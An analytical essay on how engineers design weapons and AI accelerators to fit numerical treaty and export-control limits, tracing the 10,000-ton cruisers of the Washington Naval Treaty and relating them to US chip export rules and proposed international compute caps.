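# Weapons Designed to Treaty Definitions, and What They Imply for AI Chips Under Compute Caps

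## Treaty limits, their definitions, and designs made to fit them

An arms limitation treaty lets states keep building a weapon but sets a numerical limit on it, and must define what that limit covers. Engineers working under such a treaty often build right up to the limit and put their remaining effort into whatever the definition leaves out. Naval architects did this with the 10,000-ton cruisers of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Since 2022, chip companies have done something similar with processors for artificial intelligence (AI), which need a US licence for sale to China if they exceed a certain performance. Several researchers now propose an international cap on the computing power used for AI, and such a cap would need similar definitions.

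Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes limitation treaties from non-proliferation treaties, which keep the underlying technology away from states that lack it, and from bans, such as the one on land mines, which leave the technology available but forbid the weapon. Other agreements restrict only how armies use a weapon in war. A limitation treaty permits the weapon but restricts its quantity, as in New START, the 2010 agreement between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons.

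That makes limitation treaties complicated. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime, states have generally kept to complete bans better than to rules with exceptions, and the two attribute this to the simplicity of a ban. The Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had intricate rules about which weapons each side could build, but Lamberth and Scharre think it helped that only two parties had to agree and that the limits applied in peacetime.

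### The parts of a numerical limit

A numerical limit has five parts. The object is the class of things that the treaty covers, such as warships or missile launchers, and a careless choice here can leave the rule with little to do. Before the First World War the European powers outlawed poison gas only when projectiles released it. Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915 was therefore technically allowable, on Lamberth and Scharre's reading, because the gas came out of canisters. (A separate rule against poison makes the point arguable.)

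The unit is what the parties measure. For warships, the Washington negotiators chose standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The threshold is the value of that unit at which a rule begins to apply, which for cruisers was 10,000 tons. A category boundary, such as the one between cruisers and battleships, determines which rule a weapon falls under. The total allowed limits the sum of that unit across a country's whole stock.

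Thresholds and totals encourage different designs. If a treaty lets a navy build any number of ships of up to 10,000 tons each, a bigger ship costs more money but uses up no allowance. If the treaty also limits the navy to 60,000 tons in total, each 10,000-ton ship takes a sixth of the allowance, so ten ships of 6,000 tons become a serious alternative to six of 10,000.

Some agreements set no numerical limits. The international protocol on blinding lasers forbids lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power, and Lamberth and Scharre judge that it has worked so far. Because the protocol sets no power limit, an engineer cannot design a laser to fall just under one. But other states have to judge the designer's intent, which is harder than measuring a laser's power.

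### Three kinds of conduct

Once a limit is in force, it is easy to confuse three kinds of conduct:

- Lawful design to the limit: a navy builds a cruiser of 10,000 tons because the treaty allows 10,000.
- Use of a definition the parties never settled: the Soviet Union deploys the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaces, under SALT I, a 1972 agreement that restricted "heavy" missiles without an agreed figure for where heavy began.
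- Concealed breach: a navy declares 10,000 tons for a cruiser that it knows to weigh more.

Each of these problems has a different remedy. An inspector who could weigh the ship would catch a concealed breach. A ship lawfully designed to the limit would pass that inspection, so the parties can only change the unit used for the limit or accept the result. An unsettled definition has to be negotiated, because each government can read the text its own way and no measurement will show which reading is right.

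Clear drafting helps with only part of this problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats clear lines between the permitted and the forbidden as a condition of success, and warns that ambiguous agreements can give way to widespread use of the weapon. That is a good argument for settling definitions, but even a perfectly clear threshold doesn't prevent lawful design up to the limit and, if anything, makes it easier.

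### A model of a designer under a limit

A simple model shows why designs cluster at the threshold. Suppose a designer cares about two properties of a weapon, x and y, and the treaty measures only x. Each unit of either property takes one unit of effort, and the designer has 20 units of effort available, so x + y = 20. Suppose also that the design's value is x × y, so both properties matter and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Without a treaty, the best design has x = 10 and y = 10, with a value of 100.

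Now suppose a rule limits x to at most L, with L = 6. Below 6, the designer still gains by moving effort from y to x. For example, the design with x = 5 and y = 15 has a value of 75, and the one with x = 6 and y = 14 has a value of 84. So the designer sets x at the limit and moves the four units of effort above it into y. The rule has cut the measured quantity by 40 per cent and the weapon's value by 16 per cent.

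The particular numbers do not matter much. With no rule, the designer would choose some amount x\*. As long as the value rises steadily up to x\* and falls after it, the best permitted choice is the smaller of x\* and L, and the rest of the effort goes into y.

This does not happen in two cases. The first is when the limit is higher than anyone wants. With L = 12, the designer stays at x = 10 and the treaty changes nothing. The second is when y cannot substitute for x. If the weapon is only as good as the weaker of its two properties, a designer facing L = 6 builds x = 6 and y = 6 and leaves eight units of effort unspent, because more y would add nothing. The value then falls from 10 to 6, the full 40 per cent. How much a cap achieves therefore depends heavily on how well the unmeasured quantity can substitute for the measured one, an engineering question that cannot be settled from the treaty's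 text.

Many thresholds trigger a duty, such as applying for a licence, rather than a ban. In the first example, the designer loses 16 units of value by stopping at L. If the fees and delay of getting a licence are a smaller loss than that, the designer crosses the threshold and builds x = 10. If they are a larger loss, or the authorities always refuse the licence, the threshold works like a ban.

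The model omits rivals, which matter in practice. A navy that would have been content with 7,000-ton cruisers may want 10,000-ton ones if it expects its competitor to build them, so a ceiling can raise x\*. The model also lets x and y vary independently. In a real ship, armour, guns and engines all add weight, so y has to be a property that adds nothing to the counted weight, such as fuel under the Washington definition or better engineering for the same weight.

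### AI accelerators and the two kinds of compute cap

AI accelerators are chips specialised for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Most are descendants of the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core of AI computation is matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs because they perform many multiplications at once. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a third, and counts as two operations. In 2017 Nvidia, the dominant maker, began to add units built for this step, each able to do 64 multiply-accumulates per tick of the chip's clock. Chips can also work on shorter or longer numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and allows faster arithmetic,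 but is less precise.

The usual unit for this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

A compute cap can limit the total FLOP a developer may use in a training run, or the FLOP/s of any cluster of chips that inspectors don't monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with both kinds of cap. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP, and limit unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators.

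The cluster cap is intended to make a forbidden training run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worth trying. One H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 16 of them reach about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running continuously at that peak rate, they would need two years to reach the training cap of 10^24 operations. At half of peak, the utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, they would need four. The same 16 chips would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in a little over a week at peak, so the cluster cap does much less to stop a developer from evading the monitoring requirement.

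*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for which computation to include when counting the FLOP in a training run. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The European Union's AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. If a treaty limited "training compute" without defining it, the parties could choose between these readings.

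### Total processing performance

Chips differ in design and in the numbers they work on, so a rule about hardware needs a common scale. United States export law uses total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule by the agency of the Commerce Department that administers export controls:

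TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because manufacturers' datasheets count each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The H100's datasheet rate at 16 bits is 989 trillion operations per second, or 494.5 trillion steps, so the formula gives 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives the same result, since the datasheet rate already includes the doubling.

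(The same figure turns up in the draft treaty with another meaning. Sixteen H100s together perform 15,824 trillion operations per second, because 16 is both the number of chips and the number of bits. Their combined TPP is 253,184.)

Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting a different number format. In the Bureau's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently in different formats, its highest score counts. The Bureau also excludes the faster rates that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data, which works only when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern.

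TPP does not count a chip's memory size, its memory bandwidth (how quickly data reaches the processing units), or the links between chips. In the terms of the model, TPP is x and these are candidates for y. Scher and colleagues leave memory out of their main unit because they judge that it matters less overall than operations per second, though they add a separate memory ceiling for clusters. Del Sozzo and colleagues give some reason for caution about this omission. They found that among Nvidia's best datacenter chips, 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. If arithmetic performance has been growing faster than the supply of data to work on, extra memory may be worth a good deal to a designer who cannot add more arithmetic.

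### Export controls and treaties

The parties to a treaty agree on its limits, but the United States imposes its export controls alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "unilateral controls". It restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and rewrote the technical criteria a year later, and neither step required China's consent. Applicants for export licences still had to state the total processing performance (TPP) of what they wanted to ship as of August 2026, according to the regulations reproduced on the website CustomsMobile.

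Treaties and export controls also restrict different parties. A treaty party accepts a ceiling on its own weapons in return for a ceiling on the other side's, and Lamberth and Scharre regard that reciprocity as the main reason states comply. An export control restricts what sellers may send abroad, but it doesn't limit the chips that American companies may use at home, and no other government, including China's, has promised to limit itself in return. A company that designs a chip to fall just below the threshold does so to make sales.

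The domestic thresholds for training compute in the EU's AI Act and in a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, triggered duties such as reporting and testing. They did not limit how large a model a developer could train.

No international compute cap is in force as of early December 2026. In September the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The official statements provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but do not limit computation (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Earlier that month Trump had rejected a slowdown of AI development. The executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between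 the two countries might be out of reach (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Compute caps so far exist only as proposals. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that a new international agency agree on computation limits with its member states, which would then make them legally binding at home. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States will have to threaten to restrict trade before China accepts a mutual slowdown. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their own draft does not yet exist. Work on how the two countries might check each other's compliance is also at an early stage.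 Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, were still setting out the possibilities and limits of such checks in late November.

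## The 10,000-ton cruisers of the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, mainly to stop a race in capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers at the core of a fleet. Cruisers were smaller, faster ships that scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. The treaty dealt with them in two articles (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in the Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States). Article XI forbids the parties to build or acquire any warship above 10,000 tons standard displacement, other than a capital ship or an aircraft carrier. Article XII forbids any new warship except a capital ship to carry a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre, the width of the bore.

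Neither article uses the word "cruiser". Except for aircraft carriers, any warship above either figure counted as a capital ship. The treaty barred almost all new capital ships for ten years, so a navy could not lawfully build a 12,000-ton cruiser.

The treaty also limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships and carriers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships and 135,000 tons of carriers, and Japan 315,000 and 81,000. It did not limit the total tonnage or number of cruisers, although the Americans had proposed a limit. Sir John Salmond, who represented New Zealand at the conference, explained why in an official report that the National Library of New Zealand has put online. The British delegation wanted to abolish the submarine, and when the other powers refused, it would not accept any limit on the number of cruisers and other ships available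 to fight submarines. Salmond wrote that during the First World War Britain had needed at least 3,000 such vessels to deal with nine or ten German submarines at a time. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history website, also attributes the failure to Britain's belief that it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese would accept.

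### Where the two figures came from

The usual explanation for the figures, which Naval Gazing repeats, is that the negotiators set the limit just high enough to accommodate Britain's Hawkins class, five cruisers designed during the First World War to hunt German raiders. These ships displaced a little under 10,000 tons, made about 30 knots and carried 7.5-inch guns. In *The British Hawkins Class Cruisers* (2025), a review of Aidan Dodson's history of the class, the naval historian Andrew Lambert disagrees, writing that the ships influenced later cruisers but did not create the limit.

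American plans fit the treaty's figures of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns better. According to Norman Friedman's *British Cruisers*, as quoted in the forum thread *AHC/WI*, the American admiral Henry Mayo told a British officer in January 1920 that no smaller cruiser could carry enough fuel to be much use in the Pacific. That year the General Board, the senior officers who advised on the US Navy's building programmes, recommended thirty 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. A Navy drawing from October 1919, two years before the conference, already shows a 10,000-ton cruiser with seven 8-inch guns, a speed of 36 knots and two inches of side armour. The drawing is reproduced on the website Shipscribe. The Hawkins class is probably why Britain had no reason to ask for lower limits.

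### The first treaty cruisers

All five navies laid down cruisers to the new limit within five years. Japan had started the smaller Furutaka class in 1922, but used the full tonnage for its next new design, the Myoko class. Britain ordered the first five ships of the Kent class in 1924, and Readly's *County class cruiser* (2024) describes them as designed to the maximum displacement. The table gives the usual published figures for each navy's first class, with speeds and armour as designed.

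| Class | Navy | First ship laid down | Declared tonnage | Main guns | Speed (knots) | Armour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kent | Britain | 1924 | 10,000 | eight 8-inch | 31.5 | up to 4 inches around the magazines, 1 inch beside the machinery |
| Duquesne | France | 1924 | 10,000 | eight 8-inch | 34 | about 1 inch around the magazines, no side belt |
| Myoko | Japan | 1924 | 10,000 | ten 7.9-inch | 35.5 | 4-inch side belt |
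| Trento | Italy | 1925 | 10,000 | eight 8-inch | 35 | 2.75-inch side belt |
| Pensacola | United States | 1926 | 9,100 | ten 8-inch | 32.5 | side belt of 2.5 to 4 inches |

Tonnage and gun size hardly vary because the treaty limited both, but speed and armour vary a good deal. France built a fast ship with almost no protection, while Britain accepted the lowest speed of the five in a ship meant to work alone on distant trade routes. The Japanese ship seems to have given up nothing, with ten guns, the highest speed and a thick belt, partly because it weighed more than Japan declared. The Italian ship also exceeded its declared weight.

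StMU Research Scholars, a student research site at St. Mary's University in Texas, describes the result this way: "The ceiling had become the floor." Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, likewise complained in 1927 that the limit had made nearly every British cruiser obsolete at once and had enforced a standard of 10,000 tons for all future ones.

The treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, which made it easy to choose the 10,000-ton maximum, because a navy that built smaller cruisers gained no right to build more of them. *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), published in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, says the U.S. Navy felt it needed these ships because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because other navies had them. The first motive would apply even to a navy without rivals, while the second reinforces itself, since each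 navy that builds such ships gives the others a reason to do the same.

According to William Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation* (1991), by 1927 the British Empire was building thirteen cruisers of this type, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had laid down only two of the eight that Congress had authorised in 1924. The US Navy, whose plans best matched the limit, was therefore the slowest of the three to build to it.

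### Dividing up 10,000 tons

A warship's hull, engines, guns and armour share one weight allowance. The design of the Pensacola shows how American naval architects divided it. They used "normal displacement", which includes part of the fuel, so their figures are higher than the treaty's. A ship of about 11,400 tons normal displacement was roughly 10,000 tons by the treaty's measure.

Their first attempt after the treaty dates from November 1923. Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"* lists it with twelve 8-inch guns, a speed of 34 knots, and no armour except light plating on the conning tower, the post from which officers controlled the ship in battle. It was still too heavy and too costly. In about January 1925 the Navy's design bureau drew a version with nine guns and a speed of 32.8 knots. According to Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 8*, this version was meant to show the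 General Board what it would take to hold down size and cost.

Two later designs show the trade-off between speed and protection more clearly, because both have ten guns and the same displacement. The February 1925 version was to reach 34.2 knots. In April, after a hearing before the General Board, the architects drew a version with protection against destroyer gunfire and whatever speed that left. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 18-A* gives that speed as 32.5 knots. If protection was the main change between the two, it reduced the speed by about 1.7 knots.

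Rough arithmetic shows why these features compete. A steel plate one foot square and one inch thick weighs 40.8 pounds. The table assumes that the armour covers 300 feet of the ship's length and that the engines and boilers weigh 2,000 tons. Its assumptions are round numbers, not the Pensacola's actual weights.

| Feature | Assumption | Weight counted by the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One inch of side armour | 300 feet long and 15 feet high, on both sides | 164 tons |
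| One inch of deck armour | 300 feet long and 60 feet wide | 328 tons |
| Raising speed from 32.5 to 34 knots | machinery weight grows with the cube of speed | 290 tons |
| 1,000 tons of fuel | excluded from standard displacement | 0 tons |

A designer with 1,000 tons available for protection could fit a four-inch side belt and a one-inch deck, which together weigh 984 tons. To reach 34 knots as well, the designer would have to give up most of the deck or nearly two inches of the belt. The cube rule probably understates this sacrifice, since the power a ship needs rises faster than the cube of its speed near its top speed. Guns add weight too. At 250 pounds each, 150 shells for a single gun weigh about 17 tons, not counting the gun, its share of the turret and its crew.

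Range counted toward the tonnage limit only indirectly. Fuel was exempt, but carrying more of it required a larger hull, which counted. Naval Gazing therefore concludes that an American cruiser built for the Pacific would still be weaker than an Italian one of the same treaty tonnage built for the Mediterranean.

The US Navy had already examined this trade-off before the treaty. In February and March 1921 its architects designed two cruisers, one of 12,000 tons and one of 10,000, each with eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 34.5 knots. The smaller ship had far less armour, which allowed the reduction in size and cost, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Preliminary Design Plan for a "10000 Ton Scout" Cruiser* (2008). Good protection on a ship with this speed and armament therefore required roughly 2,000 more tons, which the treaty's 10,000-ton limit ruled out.

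### What the limit cost

Archibald Hurd, a British naval journalist, wrote in 1927 that designers had been asked to put great offensive power into a hull of limited size, and that most had sacrificed protection for high speed. The justification, according to his article (available on Papers Past as *New Cruisers*), was that a fast ship is harder to hit with a torpedo and its guns keep the attacker at a distance.

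The U.S. Naval Institute article found this unconvincing. Its author called the treaty cruiser a hybrid, too slow to catch a 33-knot light cruiser and too weak to survive near a line of battleships. He thought two treaty cruisers could not last long against each other, and that a cruiser with 6-inch guns could fire two to three times as many shots a minute and would do more damage at any range where its shells could penetrate. He also described effects on the rest of the fleet. Aircraft carriers now needed heavier escorts or heavier guns of their own, and destroyers were growing larger and faster. This is one officer's opinion, written before any of these ships had fought. But his point about other types of ship is hard to dismiss, since a new standard for cruisers was bound to change what was required of every ship that might meet one.

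The Pensacola class also came out too light. According to an American newspaper report in the Utah Digital Newspapers archive, the builders had used electric welding to an unprecedented extent and light metals where they could, and had kept a large safety margin for fear of exceeding the limit. The class's two ships displaced about 9,100 tons each, leaving about 900 tons unused. On the rough figures above, that would have allowed another two inches of side armour and an inch and three-quarters of deck armour on each ship, though weight high in a ship also affects its stability.

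Designers who obey a limit normally leave a margin of this kind. Shipbuilders cannot know a ship's exact weight until they have built it, so if they aim for exactly 10,000 tons, they have a fair chance of breaking the treaty. Careful builders therefore aim lower and lose some capability. Better estimates would reduce the margin, and a government willing to exceed the limit doesn't need one. The United States could not make up the lost tonnage with extra ships, because by the time the newspaper appeared, a later treaty had restricted it to eighteen cruisers with 8-inch guns.

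### Did the treaty create the 10,000-ton cruiser?

The US Navy had designed ships like these before the conference and wanted thirty of them, so the treaty alone does not explain why they were built. The treaty did narrow the range of sizes the navy considered. In March 1921 the architects gave the General Board a choice of five designs, which Shipscribe's *Cruiser Preliminary Design Drawings* lists at 8,250, 10,000, 10,750, 11,250 and 12,000 tons. Of the fifteen designs that the same catalogue lists under the treaty, fourteen have a normal displacement of exactly 11,410 tons, and the other is an 11,500-ton sketch from 1923.

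All these figures are for normal displacement. If 11,410 tons corresponds to the treaty's 10,000, and fuel took up a similar share in the five 1921 designs, those ships would have measured between about 7,200 and 10,500 tons under the treaty. Four of the five would have been under the limit, including the "10,000-ton" one, at about 8,800. The American architects had been comparing ships of different sizes, but after 1922 they took the size as given and compared what to put inside it.

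It is less clear that the United States would have built many such ships without a treaty. Friedman reports that the government was unenthusiastic about the thirty cruisers, and that even a plan for five failed in 1921. The Navy's 1915 studies included "battle scouts" of up to 32,000 tons, but it then chose the Omaha class, which was smaller than most of the ships studied. The Navy's designs are therefore weak evidence of what Congress would have paid for.

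The case that the treaty led navies to build 10,000-ton cruisers is stronger for the European navies. The U.S. Naval Institute article says that France and Italy had been turning to fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns, and that the First World War had given European navies no reason to want the 10,000-ton type. Britain had the Hawkins class, but it most needed a large number of cruisers. The publisher's summary of Friedman's *British Cruisers* says that Britain "virtually invented the heavy cruiser" and that the type did not serve Britain's best interests.

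Hurd thought it obvious that the new cruisers would have been larger without the treaty. He noted that before the war Britain had owned 38 large cruisers averaging more than 11,000 tons, some of up to 14,600 tons with 9.2-inch guns, and that the treaty ruled out any more like them. But navies had stopped building such ships before the war because battle cruisers outclassed them. His comparison shows that large cruisers were possible, which nobody doubted, but it gives little evidence of what navies would have ordered in 1924 without the treaty.

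Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) makes a better argument for the ceiling. Even a navy that cheated had to keep its ships plausibly close to 10,000 tons, and it was better to face a 12,000-ton ship than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. This seems right to a point. Once two rivals are each building the largest cruisers they can, a ceiling stops them from building larger ones, and a larger one, the 12,000-ton design of 1921, already existed on paper. But the ceiling was also one of the reasons they were building 10,000-ton cruisers.

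Navies still raced to build cruisers within the treaty's limits. Hurd denied this, because the world's main navies had 185 cruisers built or building in 1926, down from 289 in 1914. But most of that fall came from Britain, which went from 127 to 62, and from the disappearance of the German and Austro-Hungarian fleets as rivals. In Hurd's figures, Japan rose from 23 to 39 and the United States from 25 to 37. The naval historian John Jordan also finds an unexpected race in 10,000-ton cruisers in *Warships after Washington*, according to History of War's review of the book. The review adds that the Great Depression did as much to end the race as the next treaty did.

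The treaty probably prevented larger cruisers in the 1930s and reduced the number of small ones built in the 1920s. Having fewer small cruisers mattered little to the United States, which wanted big ships anyway. It mattered more to Britain, which wanted a large number of cruisers and could have built more with the money it spent on 10,000-ton ships.

### The Geneva conference of 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other naval powers to Geneva to close the gap. Britain and Japan accepted, France and Italy declined, and the talks opened on 20 June 1927. The Americans proposed extending the capital-ship ratio of 5:5:3 to cruisers, with a total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. They wanted to put all cruisers in one category and keep the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns on each ship.

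The British proposed a strict limit on cruisers with 8-inch guns and a much looser one on smaller ships with 6-inch guns. According to Braisted, the American delegate Admiral Hilary Jones established that the British claim to 70 to 75 cruisers would bring their total to 600,000 tons, twice what the U.S. Navy had recommended.

The American figure of 300,000 tons could not satisfy both countries. It would have let the United States build thirty 10,000-ton cruisers, which was roughly what it wanted. Britain would have had to fit 70 ships into the same total, at an average of less than 4,300 tons each. A limit on total tonnage pushes designers towards smaller ships only when a navy wants more ships than the limit allows at full size.

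Geography explains much of the disagreement. Britain had bases along the main trade routes, so its cruisers could refuel often and be small. The United States had few bases and had promised in the same treaty not to build new ones in most of the western Pacific. The U.S. Naval Institute article later estimated that a useful cruiser had to be 6,500 tons for Britain and 9,000 or more for the United States. By this reasoning, a rule that favoured small cruisers would have given Britain an advantage even if it set the same limits for both navies.

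The other difficulty was that the Washington treaty let governments strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime to take guns of up to 6 inches. Britain had five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers as the United States. If most regular cruisers carried only 6-inch guns, these converted ships would come much closer to matching them. *Auxiliary Craft Ratio*, a report from Washington on the eve of the conference, archived in Papers Past, said that the Americans would resist a 6-inch limit because such guns would suit merchant ships.

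The delegates moved closer on total tonnage. Braisted writes that the Americans raised their offer to 400,000 tons, and Time magazine reported agreement on 450,000 as a basis for discussion. Jones hoped to use 250,000 tons of the American share for twenty-five of the largest cruisers, which was what the British wanted to prevent. Japan insisted on a lower total than Britain could accept. The conference broke up on 4 August without an agreement.

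The failure at Geneva made the race worse. By February 1929, the United States had built, begun or authorised 33 cruisers, 23 of them with 8-inch guns. The 33 ships totalled just over 300,000 tons, about what the Americans had offered to accept at Geneva. In 1928 Britain and France tentatively agreed to restrict cruisers with 8-inch guns and leave smaller ones free, which the General Board called "totally unacceptable". Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, places the low point of relations between Britain and the United States in this period.

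In 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson suggested counting cruisers in "equivalent tonnage", which took account of a ship's age and guns as well as its size. Under this yardstick, Britain could have more ships and the United States larger ones while both claimed equal strength. Jones, who had championed the 8-inch cruiser, now valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one, because it fired faster and was as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life kept 60 per cent of its original value, while the General Board put the figure at 50 per cent. The Board never trusted the formula and still considered plain tonnage within each category the most dependable measure. Braisted nevertheless credits the yardstick with bringing the two governments back to negotiations, which led to the London treaty of 1930 and its separate limits for cruisers with 8-inch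 and 6-inch guns.

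## What standard displacement left out, and the ships that exceeded it

The General Board trusted plain tonnage more than any formula, but a ship's weight changes during a voyage. A cruiser that leaves port with full tanks may return 2,000 tons lighter. The Washington negotiators therefore had to pick one condition in which every navy would measure its ships, and any weight left out of that condition did not count toward a ship's tonnage.

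### The treaty definition

The definition of standard displacement, printed in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, describes a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". It includes guns, ammunition, food, the crew's drinking water and all stores "intended to be carried in war", and excludes only "fuel or reserve feed water". Feed water is the fresh water that a ship's boilers turn into steam. Most of the steam is condensed and reused, and the reserve replaces what leaks away.

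A more obvious rule would have measured every ship with the same share of its fuel and stores aboard, such as half or two-thirds. According to Naval Gazing, the American delegates objected that the fuel their ships needed to cross the Pacific would take up tonnage that the Italians could use for guns and armour.

Suppose two cruisers each have a standard displacement of 10,000 tons. One carries 1,200 tons of oil for short voyages. The other carries 2,430 tons (2,470 metric tons), the capacity that Navypedia's *NACHI heavy cruisers* gives for Japan's Myoko class. The feed water figures are assumptions.

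| | Short-range cruiser | Long-range cruiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard displacement | 10,000 tons | 10,000 tons |
| Fuel oil | 1,200 tons | 2,430 tons |
| Reserve feed water | 100 tons | 200 tons |
| Full load | 11,300 tons | 12,630 tons |

At full load the second ship is 12 per cent heavier, and it can travel roughly twice as far at the same speed. If the treaty had limited full load to 11,300 tons, the second ship's designer would have had to remove 1,330 tons of hull, machinery, guns or armour. By the rough figures used earlier for the Pensacola, that is the weight of a four-inch side belt and a two-inch deck.

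The definition had two weaknesses. It applied only to new ships, while completed ships kept the tonnage given by their own navy's system, so the totals for capital ships combined figures measured in different ways. Also, as Naval Gazing points out, no ship was ever in the standard condition. A navy had to calculate the figure by subtracting fuel and water from a weight measured in some other condition, and other governments had to trust the calculation.

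### Saving weight within the rules

Britain's two new battleships, Nelson and Rodney, took advantage of how the treaty treated liquids. Designers of the period protected hulls against torpedoes with layers of compartments along each side. A layer of liquid absorbs fragments and spreads the force of the explosion, but it is heavy. The Nelson class had an outer layer of air and an inner layer that the crew could flood with water. A water layer 400 feet long, 25 feet high and 4 feet thick on each side would weigh about 2,300 tons in total, none of which counted toward standard displacement when the compartments were empty.

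Naval Gazing calls keeping such compartments dry a "decent dodge". It had a weaker legal basis than the exemption for fuel, because protective water is neither fuel nor feed water, and a ship that floods its compartments before battle arguably carries that water in war. The Nelsons displaced about 33,500 tons against a limit of 35,000, so on these round figures counting the water would have put them over the limit. American battleships' protective layers held fuel oil, which the treaty plainly exempted, although a ship burns its oil as it travels.

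Other savings made ships lighter by any measure. The Nelson class carried all three main turrets forward of the bridge, which shortened the length that needed the thickest armour, and its builders used a stronger steel that allowed thinner plates. The builders of the Pensacola made heavy use of welding, which eliminates the overlap that riveted plates need. If plates six feet wide overlap by four inches, the overlap adds about 5.6 per cent to their weight, or some 110 tons on 2,000 tons of plating.

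A reader's comment on the Naval Gazing article says the US Navy relabelled half the ammunition storage of one cruiser class as "emergency reserves". At the earlier estimate of 17 tons of shells per gun, this would cut the declared weight of a ten-gun cruiser by about 85 tons. The relabelling seems inconsistent with the definition of standard displacement, which includes all ammunition intended for war.

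The treaty's allowance for modernising old ships was larger. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship or carrier to protect it from air and submarine attack. It could use the weight for thicker decks or for bulges, which are hollow additions to the hull that make a torpedo explode further from the main structure. Thicker decks also help against shells falling steeply from long range. Naval Gazing suggests the delegates didn't realise this.

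The treaty capped "the increase of displacement thus effected" at 3,000 tons, which could be read in two ways. New engines and boilers could save an old battleship hundreds of tons, and sometimes more than 1,000. A navy that saved 1,000 tons this way could claim the right to add 4,000 tons of protection, since the net increase would be 3,000. On a stricter reading, the cap applied to the protection alone.

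The United States stretched the allowance furthest with the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which it was converting from unfinished battle cruisers. The treaty let each displace 33,000 tons, but the designers could not make an effective carrier at that weight. The US government argued that the 3,000 tons for modernisation applied to these ships too, although the allowance was written for ships that already existed. For almost their whole careers, the navy listed them at 33,000 tons, with a note about the allowance, when they really displaced 36,000, or 9 per cent more. But the Americans gave a legal reason for the extra weight, which separates this case from a plain false declaration.

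Governments also argued about guns. The treaty forbade changes to the number, calibre or general mounting of a capital ship's main guns, but did not mention how high they could point, which affects their range. According to Naval Gazing, the United States at first thought the rule forbade raising the guns' elevation, but dropped this view after Britain rejected it. The historian John Maurer, in the collection that contains Buckley's *The Icarus Factor*, writes that the United States and Japan greatly improved their battleships under the allowance while Britain did not, and that British policy makers complained of American violations.

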